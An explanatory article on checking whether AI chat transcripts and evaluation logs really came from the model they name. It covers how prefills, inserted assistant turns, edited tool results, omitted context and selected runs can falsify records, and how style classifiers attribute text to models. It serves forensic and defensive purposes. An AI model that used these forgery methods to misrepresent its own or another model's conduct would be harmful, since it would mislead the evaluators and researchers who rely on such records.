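# Verifying that an AI transcript or evaluation log came from the model it names

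## What a transcript is and how it can be false

A transcript is the recorded sequence of messages between a language model and its users or tools. Much of the evidence about how AI models behave consists of transcripts, which researchers quote in papers, companies use to compute test scores, and journalists print as screenshots. But anyone can type a transcript and put a model's name on it. Verification means deciding whether a named model produced a text, while attribution means choosing which of several candidate models did. Neither is simple, partly because a record can be genuine in some places and false in others, and partly because the ordinary software for running chat models lets a caller write the model's side of the conversation.

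### The parts of a transcript

In an invented example, an evaluator tests whether a chat model can handle refunds for a bicycle shop. The transcript opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. Here the instructions are to give refunds only within 30 days of purchase. A user message follows, in which a customer asks for a refund on order 4471. The model then produces reasoning, which is working text that precedes an answer, stating that it needs the purchase date. Next it makes a tool call, a request for outside software to run something, in this case an order lookup with the argument 4471. The shop's software runs the lookup and adds a tool result showing that the purchase was made 41 days ago. In its last message, the model declines the refund and offers a cheap repair. The record also includes metadata, such as the model's name, its settings,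 the time and the amount of text it processed.

Only part of this text came from the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its GPT interfaces, gives every message a role. The model generates the assistant messages, including the name and arguments of each tool call. The caller supplies the system prompt, the user messages and the tool results. A forger can therefore misrepresent the model's conduct without changing anything the model wrote. If someone changes the tool result to "purchased 12 days ago", the model appears to have cheated a customer.

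A model's reasoning is often unreadable in a transcript. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* has an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 answers a multiple-choice question with one letter. The response contains an empty reasoning field and a long signature string, and its usage count is 32 output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), so nearly everything the model generated is missing from the readable record. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning blocks, and OpenAI's newer interface also returns encrypted reasoning by default.

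An evaluation log is the record of a test run, including its transcripts, model name, settings, scores and timestamps. One widely used log format comes from Inspect, a testing framework built by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, an Inspect log has fields for the model, its generation settings, the creation time, the exact version of the test code, whether that code had unsaved changes, the limits on each test item, all messages and all scores. It also has fields for the input, available tools, output and completion time of each call to the model, according to *inspect_ai.event*.

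This information helps a checker, but a forger can write all of it. Inspect stores its logs as JSON, a common format for structured data, and UK AISI's *Log Files* gives the few lines of code needed to read a log, change it and write it back. Inspect's functions for editing scores record the old score, the author of the change and the reason, but an editor can enter any name as the author, or change the log without using these functions. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors.

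### The model keeps no memory between calls

Developers' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Anthropic describes its API as stateless by default, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation history with every request, and OpenAI describes its text generation requests the same way. In the bicycle test, the evaluator's software sends two requests. The first returns the tool call. The second repeats the first, with the tool call and its result added at the end, and returns the final message. The model receives its own earlier tool call as input, just as it receives the customer's complaint.

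The caller can therefore change that earlier turn or invent it. Anthropic's guide says, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." Hugging Face makes a popular software library for open models, and its guide *Chat templates* explains why this works. Software first converts the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where the role changes, and the model then continues that sequence. The markers identify the role of each passage but not who wrote it.

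A prefill is text that someone else writes at the start of the model's turn, which the model then continues. In Anthropic's example, the caller supplies "The answer is (" and asks Claude Opus 4.5 for a single token, and the API returns "C". Once the caller's code joins the two, the result reads like a sentence by Claude, although Claude supplied only one letter. Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. That restriction applies only to the last message in a request, so callers can still write whole assistant turns earlier in the conversation. Open models don't have even that limit, since Hugging Face's library can prefill the answer or the reasoning.

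Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers, OpenAI as a stored conversation and Anthropic as a message thread, which is a beta feature. Storage is optional, so a caller can still write the history by hand.

### How a model picks its words

At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier token. Software converts them to probabilities with the formula

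pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the caller may be able to choose. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token takes all of the probability. Other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens before the draw.

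Sampling means picking one token at random according to these probabilities. The software appends the token to the sequence and repeats the process. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same text.

The likelihood of a text is the probability that the model assigns to it, computed token by token:

P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

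Here c is the context, everything that came before the text. Every factor depends on c, so a checker who has the wrong system prompt computes the likelihood of the text given the wrong context.

A checker who has the prompt, settings and seed can run the model again and compare the outputs, but a mismatch is weak evidence of forgery because commercial APIs do not reliably reproduce their outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes output as only "(mostly) deterministic" for a fixed seed and identical parameters. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can still vary when the seed and the reported system fingerprint both match. The prompt must also match to the character. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* lists a single extra space or hidden character among the causes of different outputs, and a screenshot preserves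 neither.

### Four claims in one

"Model M produced this record" sounds like a single claim, but it contains four.

1. Authorship: M sampled the tokens that the record shows as its own.
2. Context: M sampled them after the instructions, messages and tool results that the record shows before them.
3. Completeness: nobody removed or reordered anything.
4. Configuration: M was the stated version and ran with the stated settings.

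Suppose the bicycle model promised a full refund on day 41. If its real system prompt told it to refund everyone, and the record shows the 30-day rule instead, then the record is right about authorship but wrong about context. It makes the model appear to have broken a rule it was not given.

Completeness partly overlaps with context. Cutting a message from the middle of a transcript changes the context of everything after it, so a replay, which means running the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model to see whether the record fits, might detect the cut. But cutting messages from the end leaves the context of the remaining text unchanged, so no test of that text can detect the cut. For example, if the model promised the refund and corrected itself one message later, a record that stops before the correction still contains only genuine tokens in their genuine context.

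A log's record of the model's configuration can be incomplete or wrong through carelessness alone. OpenAI's list of model names has both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", and a log with only the short name doesn't identify the exact version. Recorded settings may also never have been applied. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A log could accurately record the temperature the caller asked for even though it had no effect on the output.

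### Ways to falsify a record

A forgery is a record attributed to a model that did not produce it. In a splice, someone has inserted, edited or removed parts of an otherwise genuine record. Splices seem more worrying because their genuine parts will pass any test a checker applies to them.

| Falsification | What happened | Claim that fails | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete forgery | A person or another model wrote everything | Authorship | Someone with a sensational story to sell; a vendor in need of a good score |
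| Edited words | Someone changed genuine output afterwards | Authorship of the changed words | A developer softening an embarrassing answer; a critic sharpening one |
| Inserted turns | Someone wrote earlier assistant turns and the model continued from them | Authorship of those turns | Anyone who wants a harmful continuation to look unprovoked |
| Omitted context | The record lacks instructions or messages that the model received | Context and completeness | A user who coaxed the model into the behavior; an intruder |
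| Selected runs | Someone ran the test many times and kept the convenient results | Completeness of the log | A vendor reporting its best run; a critic reporting the worst |
| Different model behind the API | The server passed the request to another model | Authorship or configuration | A reseller who charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one |

Safety researchers routinely insert turns into transcripts, which is not dishonest in itself. The record becomes false only when someone presents the inserted turns as the model's own work. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogs attack techniques, considers the intruder in the table a real enough threat to list. Its entry *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* describes attackers who get into a user's account and delete or edit messages, or create new threads, to hide what they did there.

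A transcript selected from many runs can satisfy all four claims and still lead readers to a false conclusion about the model's usual behavior. If a model does something in 2% of runs, an evaluator who runs the test 100 times will see it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so an authentic transcript of rare behavior can be easy to get.

A different model can also answer without anyone cheating. Several Claude models have safety classifiers, filters that decline certain requests, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can have the API send a declined request to another model, for example from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The response then has the answering model's name in its model field and a marker where the handover happened. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns in that conversation straight to the fallback model.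 Those turns have no marker, because no model declined them. Software that logs the requested model instead of the response's model field will record the wrong name. If the API is streaming the answer piece by piece, the handover can happen partway through, so a single message can contain text from both models.

According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect stores both the requested model and the one that answered. In the Claude apps, Anthropic turns automatic switching on by default. When a switch happens, the response has a label naming the model that answered, but the label is lost if someone copies only the response text.

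### What the checker has access to

Many checkers have only the text. They can study its style and look for internal contradictions, such as a token count far too small for the answer, but they cannot confirm the metadata, because it is also text from the same source.

A checker who can also query the live model can send it the same prompts, compare its answers with the record, and ask it other questions. This access is temporary. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, so requests to it there now fail, and OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. Transcripts from these models will keep circulating after outsiders can no longer query the models.

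A checker with access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can replay the transcript by computing the likelihood of each recorded token. Anyone with enough hardware can do this for an open model, but only the developer, or someone the developer trusts, can do it for a closed one.

API responses carry an identifier, but a forger can copy or invent one, so it is useful only to someone who can look it up in the provider's records. OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default, though the caller can turn this off, and its stored conversations have no 30-day limit. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* sets a 30-day retention requirement for those two models, while customers using many other Claude models can arrange for no retention. A paper may not face a serious challenge until months after it is published, when records kept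 for only 30 days may be gone.

### How to measure a test's errors

Most verification tests give each text a score and accept it as the named model's work if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a checker tries one with a threshold of 0.55 on twelve texts. Four came from model M, and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other eight came from elsewhere, and they score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

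The test accepts one text that M did not write, the one with 0.7, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of texts not from the named model that the test accepts, here 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The test also rejects one text that M did write, the one with 0.3, which is a false negative. The false negative rate is 1 in 4, or 25%.

Plain accuracy is 10 out of 12, about 83%. But a test that rejected everything would still score 8 out of 12, or 67%, because most of the texts came from elsewhere. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of M's texts that the test accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. Here that is the average of 75% and 87.5%, about 81%. A test that rejected everything would get 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

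AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text from M scores higher than a randomly chosen text from elsewhere, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 8 = 32 such pairs, and M's text scores higher in 28 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

A test with a good AUC can still miss many genuine texts when it has to avoid false positives. In this example, the checker has to raise the threshold above 0.7 to avoid them all, and the test then misses half of M's genuine texts. Conversely, a test with a low balanced accuracy can have no false positives. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether someone had tampered with their earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of at most 68%, which combines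 a detection rate of about 35% with no false positives. In that experiment, "positive" means that the model reported tampering, the reverse of accepting a text as genuine, so a false positive is a report of tampering where there was none.

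## Identifying the source model from writing style

A checker who has only the text of a transcript can compare its wording with samples from each candidate model. Models' outputs contain unintended patterns, called fingerprints, that help to identify them. In ordinary prose, a classifier trained on a model's writing can use these fingerprints to identify the source correctly almost every time. Accuracy drops a good deal when the model is newer than the classifier, and agent logs are often even harder to identify because they are mostly commands and tool output.

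### How to build an attribution classifier

The builder first lists the candidate models and sends them all the same prompts. The prompts must match because a classifier will use any difference between the samples. If one model's samples were all recipes and another's were all legal advice, the classifier could score well by recognizing recipes, without learning anything about style. The builder then labels each answer with the model that wrote it, sets some answers aside, and trains a text classifier on the rest. Papers report the classifier's accuracy on the answers set aside.

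Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, choosing from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all of which now have successors. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and kept 1,000 of those for testing. The classifier was a language model that converts text into a list of numbers, with an added layer that uses those numbers to score each candidate. They trained it to give the right candidate the highest score. On the test answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

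A classifier like this always outputs a name from its list, even if the text was written by a person or an unlisted model. It therefore does attribution, and using it for verification requires an added rule for rejecting texts that fit none of the candidates. Those rules have turned out to be much less reliable than the headline accuracies suggest.

### What the classifier picks up

In the samples that Sun and colleagues collected, ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases like "according to the text". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Identifying the source model from only the first token of an answer was roughly 50% accurate, and a simple statistical model that only counted words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%.

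Formatting also helps identify the model. ChatGPT often put a heading above its answer and bolded the key point of each numbered item, while Claude wrote plain lists. When the researchers replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only the markdown (the symbols that mark headings, bold text and lists), a classifier trained on the result still identified the right model 73.1% of the time. Copying a chat as plain text can remove these symbols, but that doesn't necessarily make identification much harder. When the researchers told four smaller open models to answer in plain text only, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

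They also altered the answers in other ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| What happened to the answers | Accuracy among the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and markdown removed | 95.1% |
| Word order shuffled as well | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
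| Summarized in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |

Word choice clearly provides most of the evidence about the source model, since word order hardly matters and letter counts are of little use. But it can't be the only evidence, because the classifier did about as well on Chinese translations, which contain almost none of the original words, as on paraphrases. The content a model includes seems to be distinctive too. A language model that compared pairs of answers described ChatGPT's as detailed and full of background and Claude's as shorter and more direct.

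The results in the table show that information identifying a model survives paraphrasing, but each classifier had trained on texts altered in the same way as the ones in its test. A classifier trained on ordinary answers might not recognize that information in a rewritten text, and someone checking a stray transcript usually doesn't know whether anyone rewrote it or what they used. Deliberate imitation of another model is an even harder problem.

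Accuracy also improved as the classifier was given more of each answer, leveling off at about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The refund message in the bicycle shop example would be far shorter.

It is also hard to tell a model's exact size or settings from its style. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from a single developer, Sun and colleagues identified the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were hard to tell apart (63.1%, against 50% for guessing). They identified which of five temperatures had produced an answer from a single Llama model 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Of the four claims in "Model M produced this record", style is evidence about authorship and only weak evidence about configuration.

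### ATLAS and the problem of new versions

The 97.1% figure comes from a test in which the classifier had been trained on 10,000 answers from each of the same five models. Checkers rarely have training data that matches a transcript so closely. Developers release new versions every few months, and a transcript may involve a subject or system prompt unlike anything in the training set. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAABench, a benchmark that measures how much these differences affect identification, and ATLAS, a method that handles them better than earlier ones.

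MAABench has 228,520 machine-written texts from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Each family contributes four versions, and only the oldest goes into the training set. For Claude, the training texts come from Opus 4.6 and the test texts from Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. For GPT, the training texts come from GPT-5 and the test texts from GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.6-terra. Every model gets the same prompts, which are based on details of human-written texts, such as the headline of a news story. Each prompt asks for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose with no headings, lists or markdown, which removes most formatting cues. The training topics are news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. Patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in the tests, where the models also get a different system prompt that gives them a persona.

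An ordinary classifier learns whichever features best separate its training samples, and the next version of a model may not share them. ATLAS instead trains a language model to imitate each model family's writing. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and for each family adds a small set of weights trained to predict that family's texts token by token. The original weights stay fixed, and the trainable weights total 0.33% of the model. This produces five variants, each of which assigns a higher likelihood to its own family's writing. To attribute a new text, ATLAS compares the probability of every token under all five variants. These probabilities come from imitations of GPT or Claude because the developers don't publish the real models' weights.

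The obvious way to compare them would be to add up the log-probabilities and pick the family with the highest total. The trouble is that a single odd token can then outweigh all the others. ATLAS limits this by clipping. For each token, the score of family k is

rₖ = ∏ⱼ min(1, pₖ / pⱼ)^(1/T)

where j runs over the other families, pₖ is the probability that family k's variant gives the token, and T is a constant that softens the differences (it has nothing to do with the model's sampling temperature). If family k's variant gives the token the highest probability, every ratio is cut down to 1 and the score is 1. Otherwise the score is somewhere between 0 and 1. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and names the family with the highest average.

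In an invented example with two families, a text has ten tokens. The GPT variant gives each of nine tokens a probability 1.65 times as high as the Claude variant does. The tenth is an unusual surname, and there the Claude variant's probability is 403 times as high. Multiplying the ratios together favors Claude by about 4.5 to 1, entirely because of the surname. With clipping at T = 1, GPT scores 1 on nine tokens and almost 0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.90. Claude scores 0.61 on nine tokens and 1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.65. GPT still leads by 0.92 to 0.82 after averaging over the four values of T. The surname still counts against GPT, but it can't lower GPT's total by more than one token's score.

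In a smaller run with 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy from 78.24% to 82.79% on new versions, and from 66.95% to 72.07% when both the versions and the topics were new. It made almost no difference on familiar versions. Even without clipping, that run was more accurate on new versions than any of the earlier methods, which had three times as much training data, so modeling each family's writing seems to help on its own.

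Ko and colleagues compared the full version of ATLAS with nine other methods. Four, including Sun and colleagues' method (listed as Idiosyncrasies), retrain a text encoder of similar size to separate the sources directly. The other five feed statistics about the text, such as how predictable it is to a standard language model, into a classifier. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Method | Familiar versions and topics | New topics | New versions | Both new |
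|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.72% | 97.97% | 84.30% | 74.27% |
| Idiosyncrasies | 99.56% | 95.04% | 71.98% | 65.27% |
| DA-MTL | 99.58% | 95.31% | 71.08% | 64.99% |
| OTBDetector | 99.50% | 94.89% | 70.20% | 63.48% |
| DeTeCtive | 99.51% | 94.69% | 70.60% | 63.32% |
| Sniffer | 76.00% | 64.51% | 51.97% | 47.57% |
| GPT-who | 58.63% | 55.29% | 41.71% | 39.94% |
| Binoculars | 45.61% | 46.53% | 36.09% | 32.56% |
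| StatEnsemble | 74.36% | 58.07% | 38.86% | 32.29% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 44.37% | 45.29% | 35.22% | 31.85% |

ATLAS's score drops by less than two percentage points on new topics but by more than fifteen on new model versions. The first column, where five methods all score above 99%, is therefore of very little use for checking a transcript from a model released last month.

The errors also aren't spread evenly across model families. On new versions, ATLAS wrongly attributed 32.5% of Gemini texts and 13.7% of GPT texts to Claude. When the topics were new too, those shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. ATLAS almost always attributed Claude's own texts correctly. The benchmark has equal numbers of texts from each family, so if ATLAS were used to test the single claim "Claude wrote this", its false positive rate on new versions and topics (the last column) would be at least 19% overall and over 50%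 for Gemini texts. The average accuracy of 74% doesn't show this difference. How much weight a checker should give a "Claude" result also depends on how likely the other candidates were before the test.

Retraining helps, and it doesn't take much data. ATLAS scored 80.10% on new versions with 1,000 texts per family. But someone has to collect those texts before the developer retires the model.

OpenTuringBench, an older benchmark built from the outputs of seven small open models, includes a test relevant to splices. When the models had revised or continued text written by people, ATLAS, the best of the ten methods on this test, identified the right model only 41.92% of the time, compared with 99.80% for ordinary news articles. ATLAS also gives one answer for a whole text, so it can't show which sentences came from which source.

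### Why distillation misleads attribution

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns some of the teacher's abilities and a good deal of its style. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. The researchers also trained one copy of Qwen2.5 on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, although both had started from the same weights. In these experiments, style came mostly from the training text.

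Ko and colleagues also used ATLAS to look for a model's teacher, the model it was distilled from. They trained a version on only GPT, Claude and Gemini and ran it on six small models whose makers say which of the three families they distilled. ATLAS identified the right family for all six, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to it. They then ran it on widely used models with no declared teacher. The last column below shows the share of texts that none of the three variants predicted better than unmodified Qwen2.5-7B did.

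| Model that wrote the texts | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Fits none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B distilled from Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.7 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
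| Granite-3.0-8B | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo looks as much like Claude as a model that was distilled from Claude. This doesn't prove that MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs, and the researchers claim only a resemblance. ATLAS had to choose among three families, so one of them had to come first. Developers may also end up with similar styles because they train on overlapping text, including web pages full of other models' writing. The five-family version of ATLAS attributed a third of new Gemini texts to Claude. That result alone wouldn't show that Google distilled Claude, since newer models may simply tend to sound more like the Claude version in ATLAS's training set than like their own predecessors. The table is a reason to investigate where a model's training data came from, but settling that would take other evidence, such as records of the training data.

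Whatever the cause of the resemblance, a reseller who charges for Claude but secretly runs Kimi-K2.6 would pass this test most of the time. So would a forger who used Kimi-K2.6 to write a fake Claude transcript. The "fits none" check wouldn't help, since it flagged only 0.1% of Kimi's texts. It works on Granite, which resembles none of the three, but a forger has no reason to pick a model like that.

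Collecting more text doesn't stop a classifier from mistaking Kimi for Claude. Random errors average out over a longer record, but Kimi resembles Claude in most of its texts, so more of them would only make the wrong answer seem more certain. It is better to add the plausible substitutes to the list of candidates and train the classifier on their outputs too.

### Attribution of program code

Many evaluation logs contain more code than prose, and code has a style too. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models and collected 32,000 C programs. They discarded exact duplicates and programs that didn't compile, then trained classifiers on 80% of the rest. The best classifier, built on the code language model CodeT5+, identified which of five models wrote a program with 95.40% accuracy. It distinguished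 GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, which is surprisingly good for two models from one company.

Comments, the notes to human readers that the computer ignores, help identify which model wrote a program. Given a trivial task, GPT-4o explained its print statement in a comment and GPT-4.1 did not. Removing all comments cut one standard classifier's accuracy in the five-way test from 92.65% to 85.45%. Deleting the comments therefore wouldn't make a program anonymous, because the classifier could still usually identify the model from the remaining code.

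These numbers probably overstate slightly how well the method works. The researchers generated the tasks from 300 templates, using each about 13 times with different values, and every program was a self-contained answer written from scratch. In a real repository, a model edits files other people wrote and follows their existing conventions.

Code can also reveal the product that a model worked through. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. A classifier that used commit messages, the structure of each request and features of the code identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 100% is perfect. But identifying the product doesn't establish which model it used. Cursor and GitHub Copilot let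 users choose among several companies' models, and a developer can change a product's model without changing the product's characteristic patterns.

### Agent logs

The model writes little of the text in an agent log. A checker has to remove the instructions and tool results first, or a classifier may appear to identify the model when it has only learned to recognize a particular test or tool. Removing them often leaves a few short sentences and a list of commands.

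In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) measured how well short texts identify the model that wrote them. They set up decoy services for AI agents to attack, and made the agents write short texts, such as a risk assessment, to obtain fake credentials. Their classifier counts strings of two to five characters in an agent's writing and picks the model whose average counts are most similar. Among 15 models, it named the right one in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, where guessing would get about 7%. The right model was among the top three in 67% and 78% of runs. Results varied by model, from 81% for Grok-4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3. The paper's headline accuracy of 90% is higher because it also uses the model names that the agents declared, which aren't evidence of style.

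These agents had to write more prose than most tasks require, so an ordinary log might give a worse result. But an ordinary log records every command, and the commands may also help identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier study, Trace, which identified the model family from shell commands in 98% of sessions. That study tested only seven candidates, one per family, in a single scenario.

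*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) comes closest to a test on real evaluation logs. It uses public records from SWE-bench, a benchmark where agents fix bugs in real software. Oderinwale ignored the wording and reduced each record to a sequence of actions, such as searching the code, reading a file, editing, running a test and submitting. From these sequences alone, a classifier identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, and its accuracy barely changed on tasks it hadn't seen.

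An agent in this study is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Three of the ten agents each used a harness that no other agent used. One of these harnesses, Agentless, follows a fixed procedure and took 13 steps on average whether it succeeded or failed. Recognizing Agentless does not identify the model inside it. Among agents that shared a harness, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the easiest to confuse, with F1 scores of only 20% to 30%.

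Oderinwale also measured how much the agents' habits differed, on a scale where 0 means that two agents choose actions with identical frequencies. The same model in two harnesses differed by 0.533, about as much as two generations of one model family (0.518). A student model distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from its teacher by only 0.250, so a distilled model can be mistaken for its teacher here too, even with all the prose removed.

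The harness matters even more for agents that browse the web. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing of 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon. With one harness, the F1 score for the most recognizable model was 96%. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another did little better than guessing, though training on both brought the average F1 back to between 74% and 81%. Timing was the strongest cue, which is a problem for checking a log because whoever forges a log also writes its timestamps.

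The same study shows how different attribution and verification can be. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was on the list of candidates. But when the researchers took it off the list and used a detector that hadn't been trained on it to flag texts by unknown models, the detector did worse than chance on Seed-2.0-Lite in three of the four sets of tasks.

A checker who can choose the tasks can get better results. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed six short coding tasks that force an agent to make revealing decisions, such as whether to test a change or what to do when a command fails. Their system, LIDAR, identified the right model among 24 between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the harness. When they added unlisted models, LIDAR wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those models' samples as coming from listed ones, and it correctly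 accepted only 71% to 76% of the samples from listed models. LIDAR needs a separate set of reference runs for each harness and new runs from the model under test, so it can check a live service but not an existing log.

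## What an attribution score proves about one transcript

Most accuracies reported for style classifiers are closed-set results, meaning that the true source was always on the classifier's list. A claim about a transcript of unknown origin is open-set, because the true source could be a person or model that isn't on the list. The classifier will still pick a source from its list, so you can't read the error rate for a single claim such as "Claude wrote this" from its closed-set accuracy.

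Removing the list of candidates doesn't solve the problem. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave five frontier models stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models from 11 labs and asked which model wrote each one, without listing candidates. The best three (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight labs, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

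Kimi K3 shares some of Claude's habits, such as dry wit. But Opus 5.5 also attributed 88% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, even though it cited far fewer of Claude's traits in them. Desai and colleagues think that a detector often names a familiar lab when it doesn't recognize a model, so the answer "Claude" may only mean that the source is unfamiliar. Exact versions are even harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

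### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a test accepts 95% of the texts that model M wrote (its sensitivity) and 2% of the texts that other models wrote. All the numbers in this example are invented. The probability that M wrote a transcript that passes depends on the prior, which is how likely M was to have written it before the test was run. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts attributed to M came from it, the prior is 1%. The test accepts 95 of those 100 and 198 of the other 9,900, so M wrote only 95 of the 293 accepted transcripts, or about 32%.

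Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If E is the test result, then P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E). Writing the same equation for an alternative source A and dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

P(M | E) / P(A | E) = [P(M) / P(A)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | A)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a stated alternative is true. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 32%.

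The likelihood ratio depends on the alternative explanation. If the alternative is that a forger imitated M, and such forgeries pass the test 60% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.6, even though the test and M's own texts are the same as before.

| Alternative to "M wrote it" | M's texts that pass | Alternative's texts that pass | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes | A 50% prior becomes |
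|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 32% | 98% |
| Another model, with a weaker test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 14% | 94% |
| A forger imitating M | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 61% |
| A forger in one case out of ten, otherwise another model | 95% | 7.8% | 12.2 | 11% | 92% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a checker rarely knows which kind of false transcript to expect. Even when only a tenth of the false transcripts are deliberate forgeries, the forgeries account for most of the wrong acceptances.

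When the concern is forgery, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. M's texts fail 5% of the time and the forger's fail 40%, so a failure lowers a 50% probability that M wrote the transcript to about 11%.

Real substitutes can be harder to detect than the invented forger. The best detectors attribute at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Even if they also recognized every genuine Claude text, the likelihood ratio for Claude over Kimi K3 would be at most about 1.1. An attribution to Claude would then raise a 50% probability that Claude, rather than Kimi K3, wrote the text to at most 53%.

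### Why many turns are not many tests

We can't multiply the likelihood ratios of turns from one long conversation to get stronger evidence, because multiplying is only valid if the turns are independent once the source is fixed. These turns share a system prompt and a topic, and the model continues from its own earlier messages, so whatever made one turn look like M's work will probably affect the next one too. If each accepted turn has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, multiplying would give 2,256 for two turns and make the claim look practically certain after ten, which probably overstates the evidence.

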